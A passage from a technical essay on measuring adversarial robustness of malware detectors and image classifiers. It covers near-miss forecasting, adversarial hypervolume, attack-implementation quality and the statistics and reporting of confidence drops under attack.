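Pairing each of the three files that evaded with each of the five that didn't gives 15 pairs. The score orders a pair correctly if the file that evaded had the lower score. The file at 0.52 is lower than all five that the detector caught, the file at 0.60 is lower than four, and the file at 0.90 is lower than one. Ten of the 15 pairs are in the right order:

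share of pairs ordered correctly = 10 / 15 = 0.67

This share is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. A useless score would average 0.5 and a perfect one would give 1. With only eight files, 0.67 is very weak evidence. A useless score would do at least this well 29% of the time, because 16 of the 56 ways to choose which three files evade give 0.67 or higher.

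The evaluator should also calculate the share from the clean scores. If the clean scores order the pairs just as well, the scores after the failed attack add nothing to the forecast.

Even if a near miss predicts a later success, the first attack may not have helped the attacker. To test whether it did, the evaluator can run the second attack twice on each file with the same budget, starting once from the version the first attack altered and once from the clean file. If the first attack made progress, the runs that start from the altered version should succeed more often or after fewer queries.

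The choice of second attack also matters. If the second attack continues the first search, a low score partly reflects how far that search had already got. Starting over with a different method is a harder test, and closer to the situation of a defender who doesn't know which attack will come next.

### What repeated attacks on images have found

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) ran the closest experiment to this test in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They wanted to fool an image classifier with as few queries as possible, given only the scores it returned. They targeted a network trained to resist attacks and started with 1,000 pictures.

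They first altered each picture to fool three other networks of their own and sent the result to the target once. About 101 of the pictures fooled it. For each of the rest, they recorded how far the attack had fallen short:

gap = log P(true class) − log P(strongest other class)

They then attacked these pictures again with a different method, starting from the altered versions that had failed. This method uses the target's scores to estimate how to change each picture. The table shows the average number of queries needed for a given number of further successes, for each of three orders in which the attacker took the pictures.

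| Further successes | Smallest gap first | Easiest on the attacker's own networks first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,248 | 3,465 | 26,336 |
| 20 | 1,560 | 4,982 | 58,247 |
| 50 | 2,739 | 29,203 | 150,060 |
| 100 | 6,229 | 51,962 | 301,635 |

This is strong evidence that, on this network, the nearest misses were much easier to turn into successes. Starting with the smallest gaps reduced the effort needed for the next ten successes by about 95%.

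However, much of the information behind the forecast may have been available before the first attack. When Suya and colleagues attacked the same network directly from the clean pictures, sorting by the clean gap reduced the number of queries needed for the first ten successes from 25,005 to 1,070. The comparison isn't exact, because that set still included the easiest pictures, which the other experiment had removed after the first attack. Still, the failed attack may mostly have revealed which pictures were already vulnerable.

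The results were different on ImageNet, where Suya and colleagues used 100 pictures and tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The first success took 32,490 queries when they sorted the pictures by clean gap, compared with 22,178 in random order, though sorting did reduce the queries needed for the first ten. Making one low-query attempt on each picture and then sorting the failures by their gap reduced the queries needed for ten successes from 285,855 to 78,844. About three of those ten came from the low-query attempts, so sorting the failures doesn't explain the whole reduction.

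The researchers speculate that ImageNet classifiers fit natural pictures too closely, which makes their scores on clean pictures unreliable. An altered picture is no longer natural, so its score may better indicate how much more effort the attack needs to succeed. If they are right, the score after a failed attack can provide information that the clean score doesn't.

Suya and colleagues also tested whether the first attack made the second one easier. Against the CIFAR-10 network, the second attack did better from the altered picture than from the clean one for 73.1% of the pictures, but the average number of queries per success fell by only 3.8%. When the attacker's own networks were also trained to resist attacks, the figures were 95.5% and 20.5%. These averages include pictures that fooled the target on the first try, so they don't isolate the benefit of a failed attempt. Near misses were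 a very good guide to which pictures to attack next, but there is weaker evidence that they made those pictures much easier to attack.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tracked scores during an attack on five defended networks. The attack had full access to the networks and ran for up to 2,000 rounds per picture. A picture counted as hard if the attack had still failed after the last round. After 100 rounds, the pictures on which the attack would eventually succeed ranked in the top 60% by closeness to success. Later they ranked in the top 5% or even the top 0.1%.

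The early figure is not very useful because an attacker who wanted to keep all the promising pictures could discard only about 40% of the set. The later figures partly follow from the definition of success, since the attack succeeds as soon as the true class loses its lead. Liu and colleagues say only that the score can "roughly" distinguish easy pictures from hard ones.

Even a rough forecast can help the attacker. In one study, researchers added a rule that drops a growing share of the least promising pictures each time the attack restarts and runs more rounds on the others. Across four attacks on each of four defended networks, the rule lowered accuracy under attack in all 16 cases. The drop was no more than 0.40 percentage points on three of the networks and between 1.17 and 1.67 points on the fourth.

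In both studies, the attacker could see scores and change pixels freely. Neither covers malware, where the program has to keep working, or attackers who see only a verdict. The claim Berger and colleagues made about Android apps therefore still needs to be tested separately.

### Combining confidence with the size of the change

An evaluator can measure how confidence falls as the allowed change grows, instead of attacking twice. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) summarize this decline in a single number, adversarial hypervolume, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*.

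They choose a maximum change and divide it into N equal steps, with N = 10 in their experiments. At each step, they run an attack to find the lowest confidence margin it can reach with a change of that size:

confidence margin = P(true class) − P(strongest other class)

If the margin is negative, the attack has succeeded and they count it as zero. They call the curve of lowest margins the adversarial frontier. Hypervolume is the approximate area under this curve, and with the maximum change scaled to 1 it is simply the average:

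hypervolume = sum of the lowest margins at the N steps / N

A higher value means the classifier kept more confidence over the whole range. The sum uses the margin at the far end of each step, where the margin is lowest, so it slightly underestimates the area. The error shrinks as N grows.

The curve of detection rate against attack strength that Ponte and colleagues used is similar, but it records only whether the detector caught each file. Hypervolume also reflects how securely a classifier holds the right answer, so near misses lower it. The drawback is that it can hide whether an attack succeeded, as this invented example with four steps shows:

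| Classifier | Margin at 25% of the maximum change | At 50% | At 75% | At 100% | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.375 |
| G | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.375 |

The attack defeats F at the maximum change but never defeats G, and their hypervolumes are equal.

Guo, Gong and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 classifiers. An undefended network had 0% accuracy under attack and a hypervolume of 0.061, and the defended networks scored far higher on both. The defended networks often ranked differently on the two measures. The one with the highest accuracy under attack, 72.35%, had a hypervolume of 0.429, while another had a lower accuracy, 61.77%, but a higher hypervolume, 0.499.

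The two measures diverged most for their own training method, which normally uses extra computer-generated pictures. Without these pictures, accuracy under attack fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They suggest that the network had become overconfident and conclude that evaluators need both measures.

Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, because hypervolume depends on how the classifier scales its probabilities. In the rescaling example, dividing the log-odds by four lowers the confidence margin from 0.76 to 0.24. Dividing a classifier's log-odds by four for every input would reduce its hypervolume without making any attack succeed sooner.

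The measure also gave strange results for simple defences that alter a picture before it reaches the network. Guo, Gong and colleagues tested three of these against two types of attack. Accuracy under attack rose in all six cases, but hypervolume fell in five. With JPEG compression, for instance, accuracy rose from 0% to 3.19% under one attack while hypervolume fell from 0.061 to 0.0001. The researchers interpret their results as showing that such defences resist small changes but not large ones, which is hard to reconcile with a hypervolume below that of the undefended network.

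### When the attack is at fault

Hypervolume assumes that the attack finds the lowest possible margin at every step. The near-miss test makes a similar assumption, because it treats a file as hard to evade with if the classifier still detects it after the second attack. In both cases, a weak attack makes the classifier look stronger than it is.

Incomplete attacks have often misled researchers about how robust a defence is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences. The developers had already tested these defences with attacks tailored to them, but those attacks were incomplete.

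In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of the attacks themselves. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, and limited each to 2,000 passes through the network per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest change each implementation found that fooled the classifier, and took the smallest across all implementations as the best known result.

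Their optimality score measures how close one implementation comes to these best results. They plot accuracy under attack against the size of the change and take the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a better attack. The curve ends at ε₀, the size at which the best known results reduce accuracy to zero. If c is the classifier's clean accuracy, then:

optimality = (c × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (c × ε₀ − area for the best known results)

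A score of 1 means that the attack always matches the best known result, and 0 means that it never succeeds with a change smaller than ε₀. Take four pictures that the classifier labels correctly, again with invented numbers:

| Picture | Smallest change found by this attack | Best known change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Here c is 1 and ε₀ is 4. When every clean picture is labelled correctly, the area equals the average change needed, with failures counted as ε₀. The area is 3.25 for this attack and 2.5 for the best known results, so optimality is (4 − 3.25) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.5. Cinà and colleagues average optimality over several classifiers to rank the attacks.

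Different implementations of the same attack could get very different scores. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by the sum of all the pixel changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a popular library, scored 26%. ART's version restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, so it used up its allowance before it could try smaller changes. ART's version still fooled the classifier on 98.8% of pictures when changes of any size counted, so a success rate without a size limit would have hidden the problem.

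The original code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, under two other measures of the change, the original APGD scored 36.2% and 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions used different formulas to decide which changes counted as progress. The researchers also found five programming errors in attack code, some of which made attacks crash partway through. None of the 102 implementations matched the best known results on every classifier, so there is good reason to combine several attacks.

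Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that a model that passes a test with a poor attack may still be easy to fool with a better one. The same applies to individual inputs. If ART's version of APGD leaves the classifier 90% confident in a picture's true class, the classifier may be robust on that picture, or the attack may have run out of queries before finding a change that works. The score can't distinguish these cases, but attacking the picture again with a stronger implementation might.

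## Reporting partial effects beside the detection rate

The evaluator has a clean and an attacked score for every file and has to summarise them. The choice of summary can decide which of two attacks looks worse. Suppose a two-class detector with a threshold of 0.5 examines five malicious files, and two new attacks, A and B, alter them. A lowers every file's malware probability to 0.55. B lowers only the last file's probability, from 0.70 to 0.10.

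| File | Clean probability | After A | After B | Clean DRR | DRR after A | DRR after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.775 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.775 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.775 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.775 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.367 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.828 |

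The detector still flags all five files under A but only four under B, so B appears more harmful by detection rate (100% under A and 80% under B). However, mean DRR falls by 0.150 under A and by 0.097 under B, so A appears more harmful by that measure.

### Which ranking suits which decision

If the detector quarantines whatever it flags, the operator should go by the detection rate. A let nothing through, while B let through one file in five. The distance also matters for the repair, because file 5 now scores 0.10, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also flag every file with a higher score.

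A matters more to someone about to change the detector. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.60 to reduce false alarms, the detector would still catch all five clean files, since they score at least 0.70. Under A it would miss all five, while under B it would still miss only one. The fall in DRR hints at this danger, but DRR doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would be 0.775 under A at either setting. Reporting the detection rate at both thresholds would show the operator the effect of the change directly.

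DRR is more useful to a developer comparing two attacks on one fixed detector who wants to know which removes more confidence overall. Even then, the clean value has to appear beside the drop. In *MaMaDroid2.0*, the attacks barely changed the results of the nearest-neighbour models. But two of those models, when trained on the full set of benign apps, detected almost no malware even before the attacks, so their detection rates could hardly fall further.

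### Splitting the change in DRR

The two-class formulas make it possible to separate the effect of changed labels from the effect of changed confidence. For a file that the detector flags both times:

fall in DRR = (clean P − attacked P) / 2

For a file that it newly misses:

fall in DRR = (clean P − 0.5) / 2 + 0.25 + (0.5 − attacked P) / 3

The 0.25 is the jump at the boundary. It is the same for every newly missed file, so it is the part that comes from the label. The other two terms measure how far the probability fell on either side of the boundary. For file 5 under B, the three terms are 0.100, 0.250 and 0.133, which add up to 0.483. Dividing by five files gives B's contribution to the mean:

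| Part of the fall in mean DRR | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | 0 | 0.050 |
| Changed confidence, files still detected | 0.150 | 0 |
| Changed confidence, files newly missed | 0 | 0.047 |
| Total | 0.150 | 0.097 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the label part is always a quarter of the drop in detection rate. B's detection rate drops by 0.20, so its label part is 0.050. Because readers can calculate the label part from the detection rate, only the two confidence rows add information, and only the first of those describes near misses.

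The split also shows how much an evasion counts in DRR relative to a weakening. The jump of 0.25 at the boundary has the same effect as a 0.50 fall in probability on a file that the detector still catches. A's five falls add up to 1.50, so they count as much as three evasions that barely cross the boundary. This ratio comes from the formula, not from the harm an infection does. If the jump were about 0.52 instead of 0.25, B would have the larger fall in DRR.

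DRR can also be split into the ordinary reciprocal rank and a penalty for low confidence. That split would attribute a fall of 0.100 to B's changed label and a gain of 0.003 to changed confidence, even though file 5's probability fell by 0.60. The split in the table is easier to interpret, but a report should state which one it uses.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

Suppose a third attack, C, leaves the scores of files 1 to 3 unchanged and lowers those of files 4 and 5 to 0.499. Its mean DRR is 0.775, the same as A's to three decimal places. But A lowered the scores of five files without getting any past the detector, while C got two past it. The mean depends only on the total, so it can't distinguish these cases.

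A plot of paired scores can distinguish A, B and C. Each file is a point, with its clean score on the horizontal axis and its attacked score on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are files whose scores did not change, and points below a horizontal line at the threshold are files that evaded detection. A has five points in a flat row just above the threshold. B has four points on the diagonal and one far below the threshold, and C has three on the diagonal and two just below the threshold.

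The plot also shows whether the effect depends on the starting score. Under A, file 1 lost 0.40 and file 5 only 0.15, a difference that the average fall of 0.30 does not show. If the system's scores vary between calls, the evaluator can add a second set of points for clean files scored twice, to compare the attack's effect with ordinary variation. With thousands of files, the points overlap and a histogram of the falls is easier to read.

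### How much depends on these five files

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result depends on which files were in the test. The evaluator draws five files at random from the original five, allowing repeats and keeping each file's clean and attacked scores together, then recalculates the mean fall in DRR. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these means form the interval.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% bootstrap interval |
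|---|---|---|
| Fall in mean DRR under A | 0.150 | 0.105 to 0.185 |
| Fall in mean DRR under B | 0.097 | 0 to 0.290 |
| A's fall minus B's fall | 0.053 | −0.180 to 0.185 |

B's interval is wide because the whole effect comes from one file, and about a third of the draws leave that file out. The last interval includes zero, so five files are too few to show which attack would lower mean DRR more on other malware.

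Even these intervals are probably too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy. On small tests, bootstrap intervals and the usual intervals based on the standard error both contained the true value too rarely. With 100 questions, the 95% standard-error intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

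Both methods fail for the detection rate under A. Every draw from five detected files gives 100%, so the interval has no width, as if the rate were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. When a detector flags all n files, the Wilson interval runs from n / (n + 3.84) to 1, which is 57% to 100% for A. For B, the full formula gives 38% to 96%, so the two detection rates are also hard to tell apart.

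These calculations treat the files as independent, but malware comes in families of near-identical programs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in a reading test where many questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Malware evaluators should resample whole families instead of single files. If files 1 to 4 were variants of one program, the example would contain at most two independent cases.

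This kind of interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of files, not for the chance that a different attack, or the same one with a larger budget, would do better.

### Testing changed labels

McNemar's test checks whether labels changed more often in one direction than in the other, using only the files whose label changed. If b files go from flagged to missed and c go from missed to flagged, the exact version compares the split with b + c tosses of a fair coin. Under A no label changed, so there is nothing to test, and under B only one did, so p = 1. Even an attack that got all five files past the detector would give p = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 cut-off.

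*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against ever using the exact version because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the exact version wrongly found one 2% of the time on average, when 5% was acceptable. The paper recommends a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its error rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios, and it would give a p-value of 0.031 for the attack that evades detection on all five files. The older advice persists in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a library for comparing language models, which uses the exact version when fewer than 25 pairs changed.

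The test's coin-toss comparison makes no sense if the evaluator keeps only files that the detector flagged before the attack, because their labels can change in only one direction. The evaluator should either include every malicious file or compare two attacked conditions, such as the same attack with and without a defence. Comparing A with B directly also gives one file with differing labels and p = 1.

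### Testing changed scores

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the scores themselves. The evaluator ranks the changes by size, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of the falls and the rises separately. If the attack had no consistent effect, the two sums should be similar. Under A, the falls have ranks 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, which sum to 15, and there are no rises. The probability of five falls by chance is 1 in 32, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. Under B, the usual procedure drops the four files that did not change, which leaves one file and p = 1.

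If the scores of all ten files fall, p is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, even if no label changes and McNemar's test therefore can't detect the shift. Continuous scores can reveal small shifts in small samples because every file contributes, not only those that cross the threshold. *ALIBI* used this test for its small confidence drops, though its reported p-value of 0.001 for GPT-5.5 Pro's ten files is slightly below the minimum for an exact two-sided test.

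Probabilities are also less noisy than labels when a model chooses its answers partly at random. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and using that probability instead of marking one sampled answer reduces the variance of the average by two-thirds. Comparing each item's scores with and without the attack reduces variance further if the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Under A they don't, because every attacked score is 0.55, so pairing does not make the estimate of the mean fall more precise.

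### When a significant shift doesn't matter

The Wilcoxon p-value depends on the direction of the changes and their rank by size, not on the sizes themselves. If each of A's falls were a hundredth as large, taking file 1 from 0.95 to 0.946, p would still be 0.0625. If twenty files each lost 0.001, p would be about 0.000002. A fall that small would rarely alter a verdict or a file's place in a queue.

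B has the opposite problem, because its effect is not significant in any test here even though one malicious file in five got through. The evaluator should therefore decide before the test how large a fall would matter, for example one that covers half the distance to the threshold, and check that a fall of that size exceeds the variation between repeated clean calls.

Testing many detectors and attacks also produces some small p-values by chance. Comparing every pair of six detectors takes 15 tests, so Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. When Chandrahas applied it to nine language models' published scores on 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers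 to each question, which would have made the tests more sensitive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. An evaluator who tries several confidence metrics and reports the most favourable one creates the same multiple-comparisons problem.

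### Trade-offs between the measures

Rescaling can change DRR enough to reverse the ranking of attacks A and B in the five-file example, and no test can fix this sensitivity. If a developer multiplies the log-odds by ten, every label stays the same, but mean DRR falls by 0.059 under A and by 0.133 under B. A still removes 90% of the total log-odds margin, and B still removes 32%.

Raina and colleagues measured a similar effect when they ran one attack on differently scaled versions of their film-review classifier. Average confidence in the predicted class fell by 11 percentage points in the original but by only 0.03 points in the overconfident version.

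| Measure | Access needed | Sensitivity | Comparability across models | Dependence on calibration and threshold | Ease of gaming | Meaning for an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, ASR | verdicts | only when a label changes | good for detection rate at the same false-alarm rate, files and attack; ASR also needs a shared set of detected files | threshold only | easy by flagging more files, but false alarms expose it | how many files get through |
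| Mean DRR | true class's probability and rank | any change in probability, with a jump when the rank changes | poor | calibration; ignores the operating threshold | easy, by rescaling scores | little without the detection rate |
| Mean fall in true-class probability | true class's probability | any change, though changes near 0 and 1 look tiny | poor | calibration; no threshold | easy, by rescaling scores | useful if scores order a queue or feed a filter |
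| Share of log-odds margin lost | probability and threshold | any change, including near 0 and 1 | better, but uneven rescaling still distorts it | both | harder, since uniform rescaling has no effect | how much room the attack used up |
| Downgrades between graded verdicts | ordered verdicts | only when the grade changes | fair, if each grade leads to the same response | depends on where the system draws its grades | moderate, by redefining the grades | whether the response changes |

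No confidence measure in the table can replace the detection rate. The share of margin lost is the best one to add when the evaluator has scores and a threshold. Mean DRR is worth reporting for comparison with earlier work, or when there are many classes and the rank adds information.

### What a report must state

- **Files:** how many there were, how many the detector flagged when clean, how many families they came from, and how many had no working attacked version.
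- **Attack:** its aim, budget, number of attempts and access to scores, and which implementation the evaluator used.
- **Threshold:** its value, the data used to set it, and the false-alarm rate on harmless files.
- **Scores:** where they came from, the smallest step they can register, any rescaling, and how much they vary between repeated clean calls.
- **Labels:** the detection rate before and after the attack, and the ASR with its denominator.
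- **Confidence:** the change on files still detected, separately from the change on files newly missed. For DRR, also the cut-off and the rule for ties.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for each main result, whether the evaluator resampled files or families, and how many comparisons the evaluator made.
- **Importance:** the smallest change that would matter, chosen before the test, and the decision it would affect.
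- **Data:** the paired scores for every file, or at least a plot of them.
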